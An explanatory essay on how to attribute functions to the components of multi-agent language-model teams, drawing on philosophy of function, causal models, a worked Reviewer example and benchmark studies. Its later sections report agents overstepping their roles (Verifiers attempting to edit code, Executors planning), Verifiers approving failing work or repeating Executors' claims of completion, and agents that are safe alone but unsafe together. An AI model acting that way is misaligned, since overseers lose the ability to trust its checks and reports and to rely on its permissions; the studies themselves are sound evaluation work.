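# Explaining the components of multi-agent AI systems by their role in the whole

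## What it means to explain a component by its role in a system

A multi-agent AI system is a program in which several language-model agents work on one task. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads its situation, picks an action (often a call to a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter), reads the result and repeats. Developers can connect agents in a pipeline, where each agent hands its output to the next in a fixed order, or in a team, where agents also send messages back and forth and revise each other's work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that such teams are spreading in research and production, and several frontier laboratories offer teams of coding agents.

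Suppose a system has three members. A Planner breaks the task into steps, an Executor carries them out and produces an answer, and a Reviewer reads the answer and accepts or rejects it. If the Reviewer accepts the answer, it goes to the user. Otherwise, the Executor tries again. Each member is a component, meaning any part of the system that makes its own decisions. A planning module or a tool-using step inside a larger agent would also count.

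The Reviewer's specified role is the job its developers gave it in a prompt, an interface or a diagram. For example, its prompt might be "Check the answer, and reject it if it is wrong." Its realized role is what it actually does in running systems, as measured. The two can differ. With the same prompt, the Reviewer may accept nearly everything, reject at random, or catch no errors but rewrite every answer into a tidier format.

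Nothing in how these systems are built guarantees that the two agree, either. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, that developers who fix roles in advance typically use hand-written prompt templates, and that in some frameworks all the agents run on the same model. The Planner and the Reviewer may then be the same network given different instructions.

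Explanations also differ in what they explain. If the Reviewer accepted a bad sum, that may explain why one run ended in a wrong answer, but it hardly helps explain what the Reviewer does for the team across all its tasks.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, draw this line for neural networks. Local methods explain a single prediction, whereas what they call a holistic explanation captures the functional organisation of the entire trained system. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Stick a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A local method can highlight the label, but that leaves it open why the label beat the fruit. Researchers found out by looking inside the model, where some neurons turned out to respond both to images and to text, and after that CLIP's behaviour with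 written labels was easy to predict. Kästner and Crook add that the structure they care about is the one that training produced, as opposed to the architecture that programmers specified beforehand. The same caution applies to the boxes and arrows in a diagram of an agent team. (Whether a full set of explained parts adds up to an explained whole is a further worry.)

### Two accounts of function

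Saying that the Reviewer is *for* catching errors attributes a function to it. Philosophers have argued for decades about what such statements mean, mostly using organs such as hearts and kidneys as examples.

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) starts from what the containing system can do. In his example, an assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do a smaller task and the tasks happen in a certain order. Workers can do many other things, but a worker's function on the line is the capacity that helps explain how the line makes the product. More generally, a part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to do G, if and only if x can do F in s and A adequately explains how s can do G partly by appeal to x's capacity to do F.

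That definition concerns only how the system works now, not who put the part there or why. Cummins deliberately leaves out designers' intentions, and a footnote lists "complex computers" among the things whose real and intended functions are likely to differ. This view of function is called the causal-role account, and it is close to the idea of a realized role.

A component's function also depends on which capacity is being explained. Hearts both pump and make noise, and "the heart functions as a pump" sounds right mainly because people usually want to explain how blood circulates. A part can also have a function without being necessary. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had treated "the function of A is to enable P" as roughly "without A, no P". Cummins objects that the function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, yet if it stopped, a working right kidney would still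 remove the waste. For the same reason, if disabling one agent in a team doesn't lower the score, that doesn't show the agent had no function.

Cummins also says that this kind of analysis explains more when the parts are much simpler than the whole, when they differ from it in kind, and when their organisation accounts for much of what the whole can do. An agent team fits this standard poorly. If the Planner, the Executor and the Reviewer all run on one large model, any of them could have attempted the entire task, and citing the Reviewer's ability to judge answers explains one sophisticated capacity by another that is about as sophisticated. That leaves unexplained why three copies of the model connected this way do better than one, if they do.

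The selected-effect account instead defines a part's function by its past, as the effect that explains why the part is there. A heart's function is to pump because hearts are there because they pump, not because they thump. Larry Wright proposed an idea of this kind in a 1973 article, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits with reorienting the whole debate. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, makes the "because" historical. Roughly, an item has a "proper function" F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and if it exists because they did F. An item can also take its function from whatever produced it. For example, a can opener built on a wholly new principle takes its function from its designer's purpose. Millikan denied any overlap with Wright, whose "because" she did not take to be historical, and Godfrey-Smith remarks that several writers have resisted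 being read as refining Wright.

Millikan argues mainly from cases of failure. A can opener that will not open any can is still a can opener, and a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. Cummins's definition has trouble with such cases because it gives functions only to things that can perform them. On Millikan's view, proper function depends entirely on history. Millikan accepts that if a cosmic accident assembled an exact double of a living person, the thing in its chest would pump blood but have no proper function. Cummins thinks the appeal to history misreads evolution, because selection weeds out bad genetic plans but does not create the plans, and so cannot explain why an organism has the parts it has. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* takes a position in between. It agrees with Cummins that functional analysis explains a system's present capacities, and objects only to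 his excluding history entirely from the notion of function.

These accounts can assign the Reviewer different functions. Suppose its developers wrote it to catch errors, but it rejects right and wrong answers equally often. It also copies each answer into the format that an automatic grader needs, and the team's score drops sharply without it. For Cummins, the Reviewer's function relative to the team's capacity to score is formatting. Catching errors is not one of its functions, because it can't do that. For Millikan, its function is catching errors, because that is what its developers made it for. The Reviewer is defective at this function, and its formatting is a useful side effect.

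The Reviewer could have the same prompt, word for word, and differ only in its history. If an automatic search had tried thousands of prompts and kept this one because formatted answers scored higher, the Reviewer's role would be evolved rather than written by people. Its function would stay the same on Cummins's account, but on Millikan's its function would now be formatting, and the Reviewer would be working properly.

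We can use both accounts because they serve different purposes. We need a component's causal role to predict what the team will do after an edit. To call a component broken, we need a standard it can fail to meet, which can come from a specified role or a history of selection. However, neither account provides a method of measurement.

### Runs, interventions and counterfactuals

Cummins's definition leans on an explanation of how the system does what it does, and for a team of agents that is largely a claim about causes. Testing such a claim starts with a record. A trajectory is the full record of one run, from the task to the final outcome. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes it as

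τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here s₀ is the starting state (instructions, available tools, messages so far), each a is an action, each o is the result a tool returned, and y is a score between 0 and 1 for the outcome. Shah assumes a single agent. For a team, the record also has to include the messages between agents.

A pile of trajectories shows what tends to go with what, and it is tempting to stop there. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, explains why that is not enough, by sorting questions into three levels:

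- Seeing, written P(y | x): how probable is y among the cases where x happened?
- Doing, written P(y | do(x)): how probable is y if somebody steps in and makes x happen?
- Imagining, written P(y_x | x′, y′): given that x′ and y′ in fact happened, how probable is it that y would have happened under x?

Information from a lower level cannot by itself answer a question from a higher one. For example, no amount of sales data at the old price can show what doubling the price would do. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) adds the rule of thumb that questions about doing concern the future, while questions about imagining concern something that has already happened.

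A structural causal model gives these expressions a definite meaning. It consists of variables and one equation for each variable to be explained. The equation computes the variable's value from its direct causes, usually with a noise term for whatever the model leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, without noise terms. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill. Suppose the gas and the flame are both high. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with "flame = low", as though somebody had poured in kerosene and lit it with a match. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays high because the intervention affects only variables downstream of the flame.

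The team can be described in the same way. The plan depends on the task, the first answer depends on the plan, and the verdict depends on the first answer. The final answer is the first answer if the verdict is "accept", and a second answer otherwise. Each of the agents' outputs has its own noise term, which represents the randomness in how a language model picks its words. The loop from the Reviewer back to the Executor isn't a problem as long as the first and second answers are treated as separate variables.

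An intervention deliberately changes one part of a run, keeps everything before that part fixed, and lets everything after it respond. Shah's tool offers five interventions: redrawing an action from the same model, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history the agent sees, and swapping in a different model from that point on. The later steps have to run again each time because, as *CausalFlow* (2026) explains, every step may depend on all the steps before it. For teams, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method that freezes the interaction up to one agent's decision, samples other messages or actions this agent might have produced, and compares how the task turns out.

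A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened in a given run had one thing been different. Pearl points out that nobody can re-run a drug trial on the same patients to see how they would have done without the drug. One can restart an agent system from a saved state, but the agents then make new random choices, so a different outcome may not be due to the change being tested.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows this with an artificial chain of four steps, two of which have no influence on the outcome. Another step is a retrieval that determines half of the score directly. The last step determines the other half, and it copies the retrieval's result nine times in ten. Mahale takes a run that scored 1, redraws a single step, and reruns all the later steps with new random numbers. Redrawing the retrieval lowers the expected score by 0.5. Redrawing the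 step before it, which has no influence, lowers the expected score by the same amount, because the retrieval comes later and is redrawn too. If the later steps reuse the random numbers of the original run, the effect measured for the step with no influence drops to zero, while the retrieval's stays at 0.5.

Only the version that reuses the old random numbers is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. Even in that version, an effect of zero doesn't show that the retrieval had no influence, because its direct influence and its influence through the copying step cancel exactly in about one run in ten on this chain. Reusing the random numbers is also hard. Shah observes that commercially hosted models vary between identical calls even at the setting that should remove randomness, although a single local model with a fixed seed replays exactly.

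Mahale separates two ways a step can affect the outcome. Its direct effect is what remains when all later actions are held fixed as they were in the original run. The rest of its effect comes from changing what later components do. The Planner is an extreme case because it writes none of the answer itself. If the Executor's and the Reviewer's actions are held fixed, changing the plan does not change the answer.

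### The Reviewer in numbers

This example leaves out the Planner and uses made-up figures for the Executor and the Reviewer. The Executor is right 60% of the time. The Reviewer rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. After a rejection, the Executor makes one more attempt, independent of the first, and that second answer is final.

Out of 1,000 tasks, the Executor at first gets 600 right and 400 wrong. The Reviewer rejects 60 of the right answers and 320 of the wrong ones. The Executor redoes those 380 tasks and gets 60% of them, or 228, right. Together with the 540 right answers that the Reviewer accepted, this gives the team 768 right answers and raises accuracy from 60% to 76.8%.

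Pearl's levels give different results for this team. In the logs, runs succeed 87% of the time (540 out of 620) when the Reviewer accepted the first answer and 60% of the time when it rejected it. Under intervention, rejection does not lower accuracy, which is 60% whether the Reviewer is forced to accept everything or to reject everything. When it rejects everything, every task gets the Executor's second attempt. The entire gain of 16.8 points comes from the match between verdicts and answers, so an experimenter who compared only "always accept" with "always reject" would wrongly conclude that the Reviewer does nothing.

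Comparing each run with what would have happened without the Reviewer shows where the 16.8-point gain comes from. In 19.2% of runs, the Reviewer rejected a wrong answer and the retry was right, so the run would have failed if the Reviewer had accepted. In 2.4%, it rejected a right answer and the retry was wrong. In the other 78.4%, the outcome would have been the same without it. The gain is 19.2 minus 2.4. The Reviewer therefore saved about one run in five, and most runs, explained individually, would not show what it does for the team.

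The general formula is short. Let p be the Executor's accuracy, s the share of wrong answers that the Reviewer rejects, and f the share of right answers that it rejects. Final accuracy is p(1 − f) + p[pf + (1 − p)s], and subtracting p leaves

gain = p(1 − p)(s − f)

With an Executor that is right 95% of the time, the same Reviewer adds 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.3 points. Its prompt and its skill at telling right from wrong have not changed, but there are fewer wrong answers to fix, and most of the answers it rejects are now right. Out of 1,000 tasks, it rejects 95 right answers and 40 wrong ones. The Reviewer would also add nothing if the Executor were always wrong, because the retries would fail too. And if a Reviewer rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, s − f is zero and it adds nothing, however many retries it triggers.

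The Reviewer's contribution therefore depends on its setting, including the easily overlooked assumption that a retry is independent of the first answer. This assumption inflates the contribution, since a model that got a task wrong once may well get it wrong again. Suppose a retry succeeds 30% of the time after a wrong first answer and 80% of the time after a right one, which still averages 60%. The gain is then 8.4 points, half of what it was.

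The Reviewer's contribution also depends on how it is measured, as Cummins's definition would suggest. The Reviewer raises accuracy by five times as many points with the weak Executor as with the strong one, but it removes a smaller share of the weak Executor's errors (42%, compared with about two thirds of the strong one's).

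## Why understanding every part may not explain the whole

When the Executor improved, the Reviewer's contribution fell from 16.8 points to 3.3, although the Reviewer had not changed. Someone who had studied only the Reviewer would not have predicted this, but someone who had also studied the Executor and knew where each answer and verdict goes could have worked out both numbers. This may not always work, so understanding each agent and the connections between them may not be enough to understand the team.

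John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that joining interpretable pieces in a way one understands does not necessarily produce an interpretable system. Wentworth understands how a transistor behaves (a high voltage on its gate lets current flow), how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, how to write machine code and a compiler, and how to program and train a neural network from scratch. This knowledge covers all the pieces of a neural network and how they connect, but Wentworth still does not really understand what goes on inside a trained network.

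This one counterexample is enough to show that understanding every part does not guarantee understanding the whole. Understanding the whole may still be possible. A pocket calculator also consists of transistors, and engineers understand it very well. The counterexample does not establish how often understanding the parts will not be enough.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property "compositional" if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. The paper proves that safety, defined as never calling a dangerous program, is not compositional by constructing pairs of agents that are safe alone on every input but unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a similar proof using only three capabilities. If a forbidden capability requires two others at once, and each of two agents has a different one of those, neither agent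 can reach the forbidden capability alone, but together they can. These theorems concern safety, so they are not evidence about interpretability, but they have the same logical form as Wentworth's argument and the same limit.

### Factories, kernels and natural language

People who discussed the argument with Wentworth mostly accepted it but disputed how much it matters. One reply was that people who want to break problems into small, understandable pieces think engineers can choose pieces that add up to something understandable, and never claimed that any pieces would do. The examples were chip factories, the Linux kernel (tens of millions of lines of code) and military operations involving millions of soldiers. On this view, the remaining work is mostly a big engineering project, and the real worry is that an equally powerful system that nobody understands may be much easier to build.

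Another commenter doubted that people understand these examples so well, arguing that they have a high-level picture but not one that supports solid guarantees. Both replies seem right, since they concern different levels of understanding. A programmer can understand a kernel well enough to repair it but not well enough to guarantee that it will never fail.

A third commenter thought that the transistor case settles the question only at the extreme, and that in less extreme cases the answer depends on the number of components and the quality of their interfaces. Even a fairly big network might behave as its parts suggest if the interfaces allow few strange interactions. An agent team has only a handful of components, compared with billions in a chip, but its interfaces are less clean because agents mostly communicate in ordinary language.

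The commenter guessed that people who are optimistic about building systems out of many cooperating humans or agents think language is a good interface. This surprised Wentworth, who had thought it obvious that language loses information and is a poor interface. Someone else objected that every useful abstraction loses information. Wentworth answered that the meanings of words are rarely the problem, since two people seldom disagree about what "tree" means. Much more often, a person fails to express what they want, like a client who cannot explain it to a seller.

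Agents can fail in the same way. Suppose a user asks for a cheap flight that lands before noon, and the Planner tells the Executor to "book the cheapest flight". The Executor understands every word and books the cheapest flight, which lands at six in the evening. Someone reading the log can understand every message and still miss the cause, because no message to the Executor mentioned the noon deadline. Developers could fix this gap by requiring the Planner to fill in a field for constraints. That supports the engineers' reply, though somebody has to know which fields to require.

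The interface between agents also includes the order of their messages. According to the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), changing only the order of roles can greatly change a system's outcomes, even when every agent is instructed to follow the same standards. Each agent reads the conversation so far, so describing how it behaves alone leaves out much of what it responds to.

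### Explaining a model, a decision or a run

Most interpretability research studies neural networks, but a network is only part of an agent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish model-level from system-level explanations. A language model takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A system is software that uses the model to do something. The simplest systems add only a rule for picking the token, while more elaborate ones add tools, automated prompts or several models. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the causes of a network's behaviour inside the network, so it is model-level by their definition. They regard this focus on models as an accident of the field's history, and see room for a new field that explains systems.

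The distinction matters if the Planner, the Executor and the Reviewer all run on one network. A complete explanation of that network would cover how it responds to the Reviewer's prompt, but not that the surrounding code sends rejected answers back to the Executor. Without that step, the Reviewer would contribute nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue this about multi-agent systems by analogy, saying that studying individual birds or traders may not explain a flock or a market. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of agent teams.

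*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi et al., 2026) describes an agent that misperceives something at step t. The mistake narrows its reasoning at t+2, affects its choice of tool at t+4 and makes the run fail at t+7. An explanation of the last action may be correct about why the agent chose it, given the information it had, and still miss the earlier mistake that made the run fail. It is also hard to compare explanations of different components. One may highlight pixels, another may highlight words and a third may list tool calls, and there is no common scale for deciding which component was at fault.

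*Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability*, a follow-up position paper by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, turns this into a framework that combines five layers of analysis with five stages of deployment. Lightweight monitoring runs all the time, and an incident triggers deeper analysis. In their example, a system's palliative-care referrals drift, and they trace the drift to how the system weights its memory and hands work over.

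The seven-step failure is hypothetical, and the palliative-care case illustrates the framework without testing it. The group does establish a point of logic, which is that an explanation of one decision takes that decision's inputs as given. This rules out explaining a failed run by one decision alone, but not by a chain of decisions. An investigator can explain the action at t+7, then the step that produced its misleading input, and so on back to t. Whether such chains stay accurate and short enough to follow is an empirical question.

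In *From Features to Actions*, some of the same researchers (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) had single agents attempt 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web tasks. A language model then checked each log for six kinds of problem, without seeing whether the run had succeeded. On the airline tasks, it flagged the agent for losing track of the current state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

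They also trained a simple classifier to predict success from the six flags and applied SHAP, a standard method that scores how much each input pushes a prediction up or down. SHAP gave a sensible ranking of which problems matter overall but could not locate what went wrong in a particular run. This was almost inevitable because the classifier received only six yes-or-no labels per run and no information about steps, whereas the language model had read the whole log. The reported results don't compare the language model's diagnoses with known causes of failure, so they don't establish that reading the log finds the right step.

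The paper's numbers also need careful reading. According to the abstract, losing track "reduces success probability by 49%", but this is a correlation, and hard tasks could cause both the confusion and the failure. On the web tasks, bad tool choices occurred only in failed runs, but there were only two successful runs to compare them with. The airline percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, while the paper's table of outcomes lists 28 and 22.

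*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, gives better evidence that familiar methods struggle with long runs. They studied a web agent, built on a small model, that took 2,071 actions over 300 episodes. In 32.6% of them it tried to use a button, field or other page element that was not on its list of options. A common way to find the cause of such an error is to compare two nearly identical runs, one correct and one not. To make such pairs, the researchers took correct actions and deleted the chosen option from the list. The agent invented an element in only 38% of these cases and otherwise picked another valid option. After one more step, the two runs were on such different pages that comparing them made little sense.

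This supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. A classifier that read the model's internal state just before it wrote an action predicted an invented element fairly well, scoring 0.80 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers take this as a sign that the failure starts before it becomes visible. It does start before the output, but the internal state belongs to the same step as the action, so the result does not show that an earlier step was responsible.

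### When explanations of the parts do add up

If composition sometimes works and sometimes fails, a test would help. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) gives one for neural networks, though its parts need not be layers or neurons. The test starts from a wiring diagram, where boxes represent components and wires represent what passes between them. Each box has a behaviour, which is what it computes, and is given an explanation in terms people understand.

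An explanation based on the diagram has to agree with one based on behaviour. Otherwise, a box could get the explanation "catches errors" because its label is "Reviewer". The explanation must also be detailed enough to rebuild the box's behaviour from it. "A mathematical function" is a true description of almost any component, but nobody could rebuild the component from it. If f is the real behaviour of a box and f* is the behaviour rebuilt from its explanation, the requirement for every box is

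d(f, f*) ≤ ε

where d is some measure of how different two behaviours are and ε is the error one will tolerate. The explained parts, connected as in the diagram, should then reproduce the behaviour of the whole.

Gauderis and colleagues write that matching every component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. The recovery is exact when ε is zero. When ε is positive, errors can add up, by an amount that depends on d. Suppose d measures a part's error as the largest difference between the probabilities that its real and rebuilt versions give to any set of outputs, averaged over the inputs the part gets in the running team. We can then replace the real parts with rebuilt ones, one at a time, starting from the end of the diagram. Each replacement changes the probabilities of the final outcomes by at most that part's error, because later parts cannot magnify a difference in probability.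 Four parts with errors of 2 percentage points each would change the probability of any final outcome by at most 8 points.

These diagrams connect boxes only in sequence or side by side, so the Executor's first and second attempts need separate boxes, as they needed separate variables in the causal model. A team that could revise indefinitely, or whose agents chose which agent to call next, would be harder to draw.

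Suppose we explain the Executor and the Reviewer by their rates in the earlier example, with the Executor right 60% of the time on any attempt. Combining these explanations as the diagram shows predicts 76.8% accuracy for the team. But if retries are less accurate after a wrong first answer, as in the variant that halved the Reviewer's gain, the team's accuracy is 68.4%. The prediction is 8.4 points too high, even though each statement about a part is true on average over all tasks.

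The prediction goes wrong on the second attempt. Only the 380 tasks in 1,000 that the Reviewer rejected get a second attempt, and the Executor had already failed most of them. The retry gets 38% of these tasks right instead of 60%. An explanation that let the retry's success depend on the first answer would correct the prediction completely. An agent therefore has to be tested on the inputs that the rest of the team sends it, not just on a general set of tasks. Editing one agent may also change the inputs that another receives.

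Checking only the final accuracy is also risky, because errors in an explanation can cancel out. With independent retries, the team does score 76.8%. Somebody might wrongly explain the Reviewer as rejecting 70% of wrong answers and no right ones. That explanation also predicts 76.8%, because the two rejection rates still differ by 70 points. But a developer who relied on it when planning to send rejected answers to a human expert would expect 280 rejected answers per 1,000 and get 380.

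Matching every box separately misses regularities that span several components, as Gauderis and colleagues point out for neural networks. For example, the Planner and the Executor might share a convention that makes sense only when one looks at both. One could draw a single box around the two, but that box would be more complicated. A later section covers attempts to measure information that agents carry jointly.

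Wentworth's transistor example meets the test for matching behaviour, because correct descriptions of every transistor, combined according to the wiring, reproduce the trained network's behaviour. But the result is useless as an explanation because no human could follow billions of parts. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also ask for the shortest explanation that stays within the permitted error, counting both the descriptions of the boxes and the diagram that connects them. In their worked example, a toy classifier of animals and colours, removing an unneeded connection cuts the description from 1,824 bits to 1,744. They have not tried the method on a team of agents.

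Such a team poses the opposite difficulty to the transistors. Its diagram is simple, but each box contains an entire language model, and no short description captures everything that model might do. Anyone explaining the team therefore has to choose which behaviour to describe accurately. Describing the Reviewer by two rejection rates may be enough to predict accuracy, but it would not help predict what the Reviewer writes to the Executor when it rejects an answer.

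## Checking whether a component does its assigned job

Two rejection rates are enough to predict how much the Reviewer adds to its team's accuracy, but neither is in its prompt. Calling a component a "Verifier" is therefore a hypothesis about its behaviour, and it may be wrong. For example, the component may give the same verdict when a right answer is swapped for a wrong one, or it may redo the Executor's work to judge it.

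Role labels sometimes have little effect. In experiments for Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. One prompt had them form teams, another specified which kinds of team to form, and a third made one agent the CEO. The results differed little between prompts, but all the games were so bad that a difference might not have shown.

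A good outcome doesn't show that a component did its assigned job either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a run in which a coordinator filed a report based on a colleague's confirmation without checking it. The confirmation happened to be real, so the run got full marks, but a false one could have gone through the same way.

Researchers have tested whether agents do the jobs their role labels describe by logging which agent does which work, restricting what each agent can read and change, and varying an agent's input to see whether its output responds as its role requires.

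### Logging who does what

Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, call a turn "role drift" when the agent does another role's work, such as when a verifier starts planning. They ran teams of ten and twelve agents on three benchmarks, and an automated judge decided whether each turn fitted the agent's role. When only prompts assigned the roles, 64% to 73% of turns fitted.

It isn't clear what this score measures. A single agent that did everything itself, and so had no other agents' work to take over, scored 62% to 68%. The prompted teams scored only 2 to 6 points higher in each comparison. Either the prompts did little to divide the work among the agents, or the judge is poor at detecting such a division.

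An agent that follows its instructions can also look unfaithful to its role in the logs. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) studied a system in which a critical, a balanced and a charitable advocate assess political statements. A language model that classified the advocates' texts by stance recognised only 15 of the charitable advocate's 150 texts as charitable. But the prompt had told that advocate that fact-checking results always take priority over its role. When Dietrich then asked it to look for a valid core even in statements that the facts contradicted, about 40% of its texts were classified as charitable. These included all 44 texts in which the advocate rated the statement as at least largely plausible, and none of the 71 in which it rated the statement as distorted. The specified role contained two instructions that could conflict, and counting departures from the role doesn't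 show which one the agent was following.

### Enforcing roles with permissions

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) enforces the division of labour through the operating system rather than through the prompt. The benchmark has 851 task templates, which generate 931 tasks. Most templates (650) adapt bug reports from open-source software. Another 161 are original tasks in which a critical requirement appears only in the full specification.

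Each agent works in its own container, an isolated environment holding only the files and tools that its role allows. This prevents any single agent from doing all three of reading the specification, changing the code and certifying the result. The Planner reads the specification and sends messages, but cannot touch the code. The Executor edits and runs the code, but sees only a short brief, not the specification. The Verifier reads the specification, the code and the Executor's logs and gives the final verdict, but cannot edit or run anything.

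Kim and colleagues compare five conditions:

- Solo: one agent with the specification and all the tools
- Restricted: one agent with the Executor's tools and no specification
- Full Team: Planner, Executor and Verifier
- No Plan: Executor and Verifier
- No Evaluate: Planner and Executor

From three of these they calculate a Teamwork Necessity Index (TNI), the share of the loss from withholding the specification that the team makes up:

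TNI = (S_team − S_restricted) / max(0.05, S_solo − S_restricted)

Each S is a score between 0 and 1. If a single agent scores 0.70 with the specification and 0.30 without it, and the team scores 0.60, the TNI is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The team recovered three quarters of the score lost without the specification. The 0.05 prevents division by a tiny gap. In one of the benchmark's real tasks, a broken build in three programming languages, the scores were 0.45 for Solo, 0.10 for Restricted and 1.00 for the team. The formula gives about 2.6, though the paper prints 2.00. The value is above 1 because the team outscored even the unrestricted Solo agent.

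A high TNI doesn't show that the Planner did its job. The Verifier also reads the specification and can send feedback to the Executor, so the missing requirement may have reached the Executor through the Verifier.

To find out what enforcement changes, Kim and colleagues ran 25 tasks with three families of models, once with roles set only by prompts and once with enforced roles. The teams passed 42.7% of runs with prompt-only roles and 40.5% with enforced roles, a difference well within chance. But the Verifier's attempts to edit the Executor's code fell from 256 to 72 with enforcement, a change that can't be seen in the pass rates.

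However, the agents broke role rules about as often with enforcement as without it. The share of turns with a violation barely moved, from 6.4% to 6.2%. Permissions seem to have changed the kind of violation more than the amount. Instances of the Executor doing its own planning rose from 261 to 416, perhaps because an Executor that cannot see the specification has to work out more for itself.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The confidence interval for each pass rate is about 15 points wide, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Also, the prompt-only agents shared a message history while the enforced agents did not, so the separate histories may account for some of the fall in Verifier edits. A third condition, with enforced permissions and a shared history, could have separated the effect of enforcement from that of separate histories, but a quota problem spoiled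 48 of its 150 runs.

Maliha and colleagues, by contrast, found that enforcing roles improved results. Their system checks each message against a list of what the sender's role must and must not do, and a model rewrites messages that break the rules before other agents read them. In a mixed team of twelve agents, success on a benchmark of office workflows rose from 59.2% to 76.4%. But rewriting faulty messages might help even if roles didn't matter. Rewriting the same number of messages without checking roles would test that.

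Permissions need checking too. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes what a system's settings nominally allow from what its agents can actually bring about. Two configurations of the coding agent OpenCode, "Build" and "Plan", allowed the same outcomes despite their different nominal permissions. An added agent may also only duplicate a power that another agent already had. For example, a Verifier is no safeguard if the Executor can release an answer without it.

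### What the Verifiers contributed

Kim and colleagues also tried every way of assigning three small models to the three roles, which gave 27 teams and 2,025 runs. Only 1,083 runs ended with a verdict. The automatic grader rejected the submissions from 778 of these runs and passed the other 305. The Verifiers had approved 384 (49.4%) of the submissions the grader rejected, but had rejected only 20 of those it passed.

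The other 942 runs had no valid verdict because of timeouts, technical errors or unfinished turns. If we count them all as bad submissions that the Verifier rejected, the rate of wrong approvals falls to 384 out of 1,720, or 22.3%. That is generous to the Verifiers, because it credits them with catching errors in runs where they gave no valid verdict.

The pooled figure also hides big differences between models. In the earlier formula, a Reviewer's contribution was proportional to s − f, the share of wrong answers it rejects minus the share of right answers it rejects. The same quantity can be worked out for these Verifiers:

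| Verifier | Approves failing work | Rejects passing work | s − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36% | 3% | 60 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 0% | 40 points |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 77% | 19% | 4 points |

In the same role, GPT-5.4 Mini distinguished good work from bad fairly well, while Gemini-3 Flash hardly did. These rates cover only final submissions and omit errors that a Verifier caught and the Executor then fixed, so the Verifiers may have been more useful than the table suggests.

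Some Verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the Executor's claim that it had finished. But their job was also hard, because they could not run the code and depended on the Executor's logs. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents that only exchange messages cannot learn anything that their combined observations did not already contain. In its experiments, adding reviewers left performance at chance on tasks with a hidden event, while adding one sentence that stated the event led to 40 out of 40 being solved. A Verifier that reads old logs may be unable to find a fault that appears only when the code is run in a new way. A Verifier that could run its own tests might do much better.

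To measure what each role contributes, Kim and colleagues ran 155 tasks under all five conditions. Removing the Verifier raised the team's average partial score (the share of the grader's checks passed) by 5.5 points. Adding the Planner to a team without one raised it by 2.4 points. In a separate analysis of 15 tasks, the Planner's messages contained 79% of the key terms from the specification, but only 24% appeared in the Executor's commands and their results. The Executor could have followed a requirement without repeating its wording, so 24% is a lower limit on how much of the specification reached it.

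The Verifier's poor result may partly reflect the model used, since every agent in those 155 tasks ran on Gemini-3 Flash, which was the worst at verifying. An uninformative Verifier can also do harm. In one task, which involved a bug in the web framework Django, it requested an unnecessary safeguard, and the Executor broke a working test while adding it. Kim and colleagues attribute losses on easy tasks to "Verifier edits", but their system doesn't permit the Verifier to edit, so bad feedback is the more likely cause.

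Their results for 13 models on 90 tasks are much more mixed. Removing the Verifier lowered the pass rate for seven models, raised it for five and left one unchanged. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 37.8% to 33.3%, while GPT-5.4 rose from 27.8% to 34.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 28.9% to 1.1%, but something other than the loss of checking must have gone wrong in those runs, because the same model passed 31.1% of tasks with neither a Planner nor a Verifier.

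*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) also found that the choice of model matters more than the label. It tested teams in which a verifier checks the plan. When one model filled all three roles, the team did no better than a single agent. The only team that clearly beat the best pair of agents had a verifier that was itself a better planner than the planner. (Experiments that delete role prompts under matched budgets come in the next section.)

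Teams seem to help when a single agent struggles and hurt when it is already doing well, as Kim and colleagues conclude. Over the 155 tasks, the Full Team beat Solo by only 0.5 points on average. It gained 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where Solo did worst and 8.8 on the next fifth, but lost between 6.8 and 10.1 points on each of the other three fifths.

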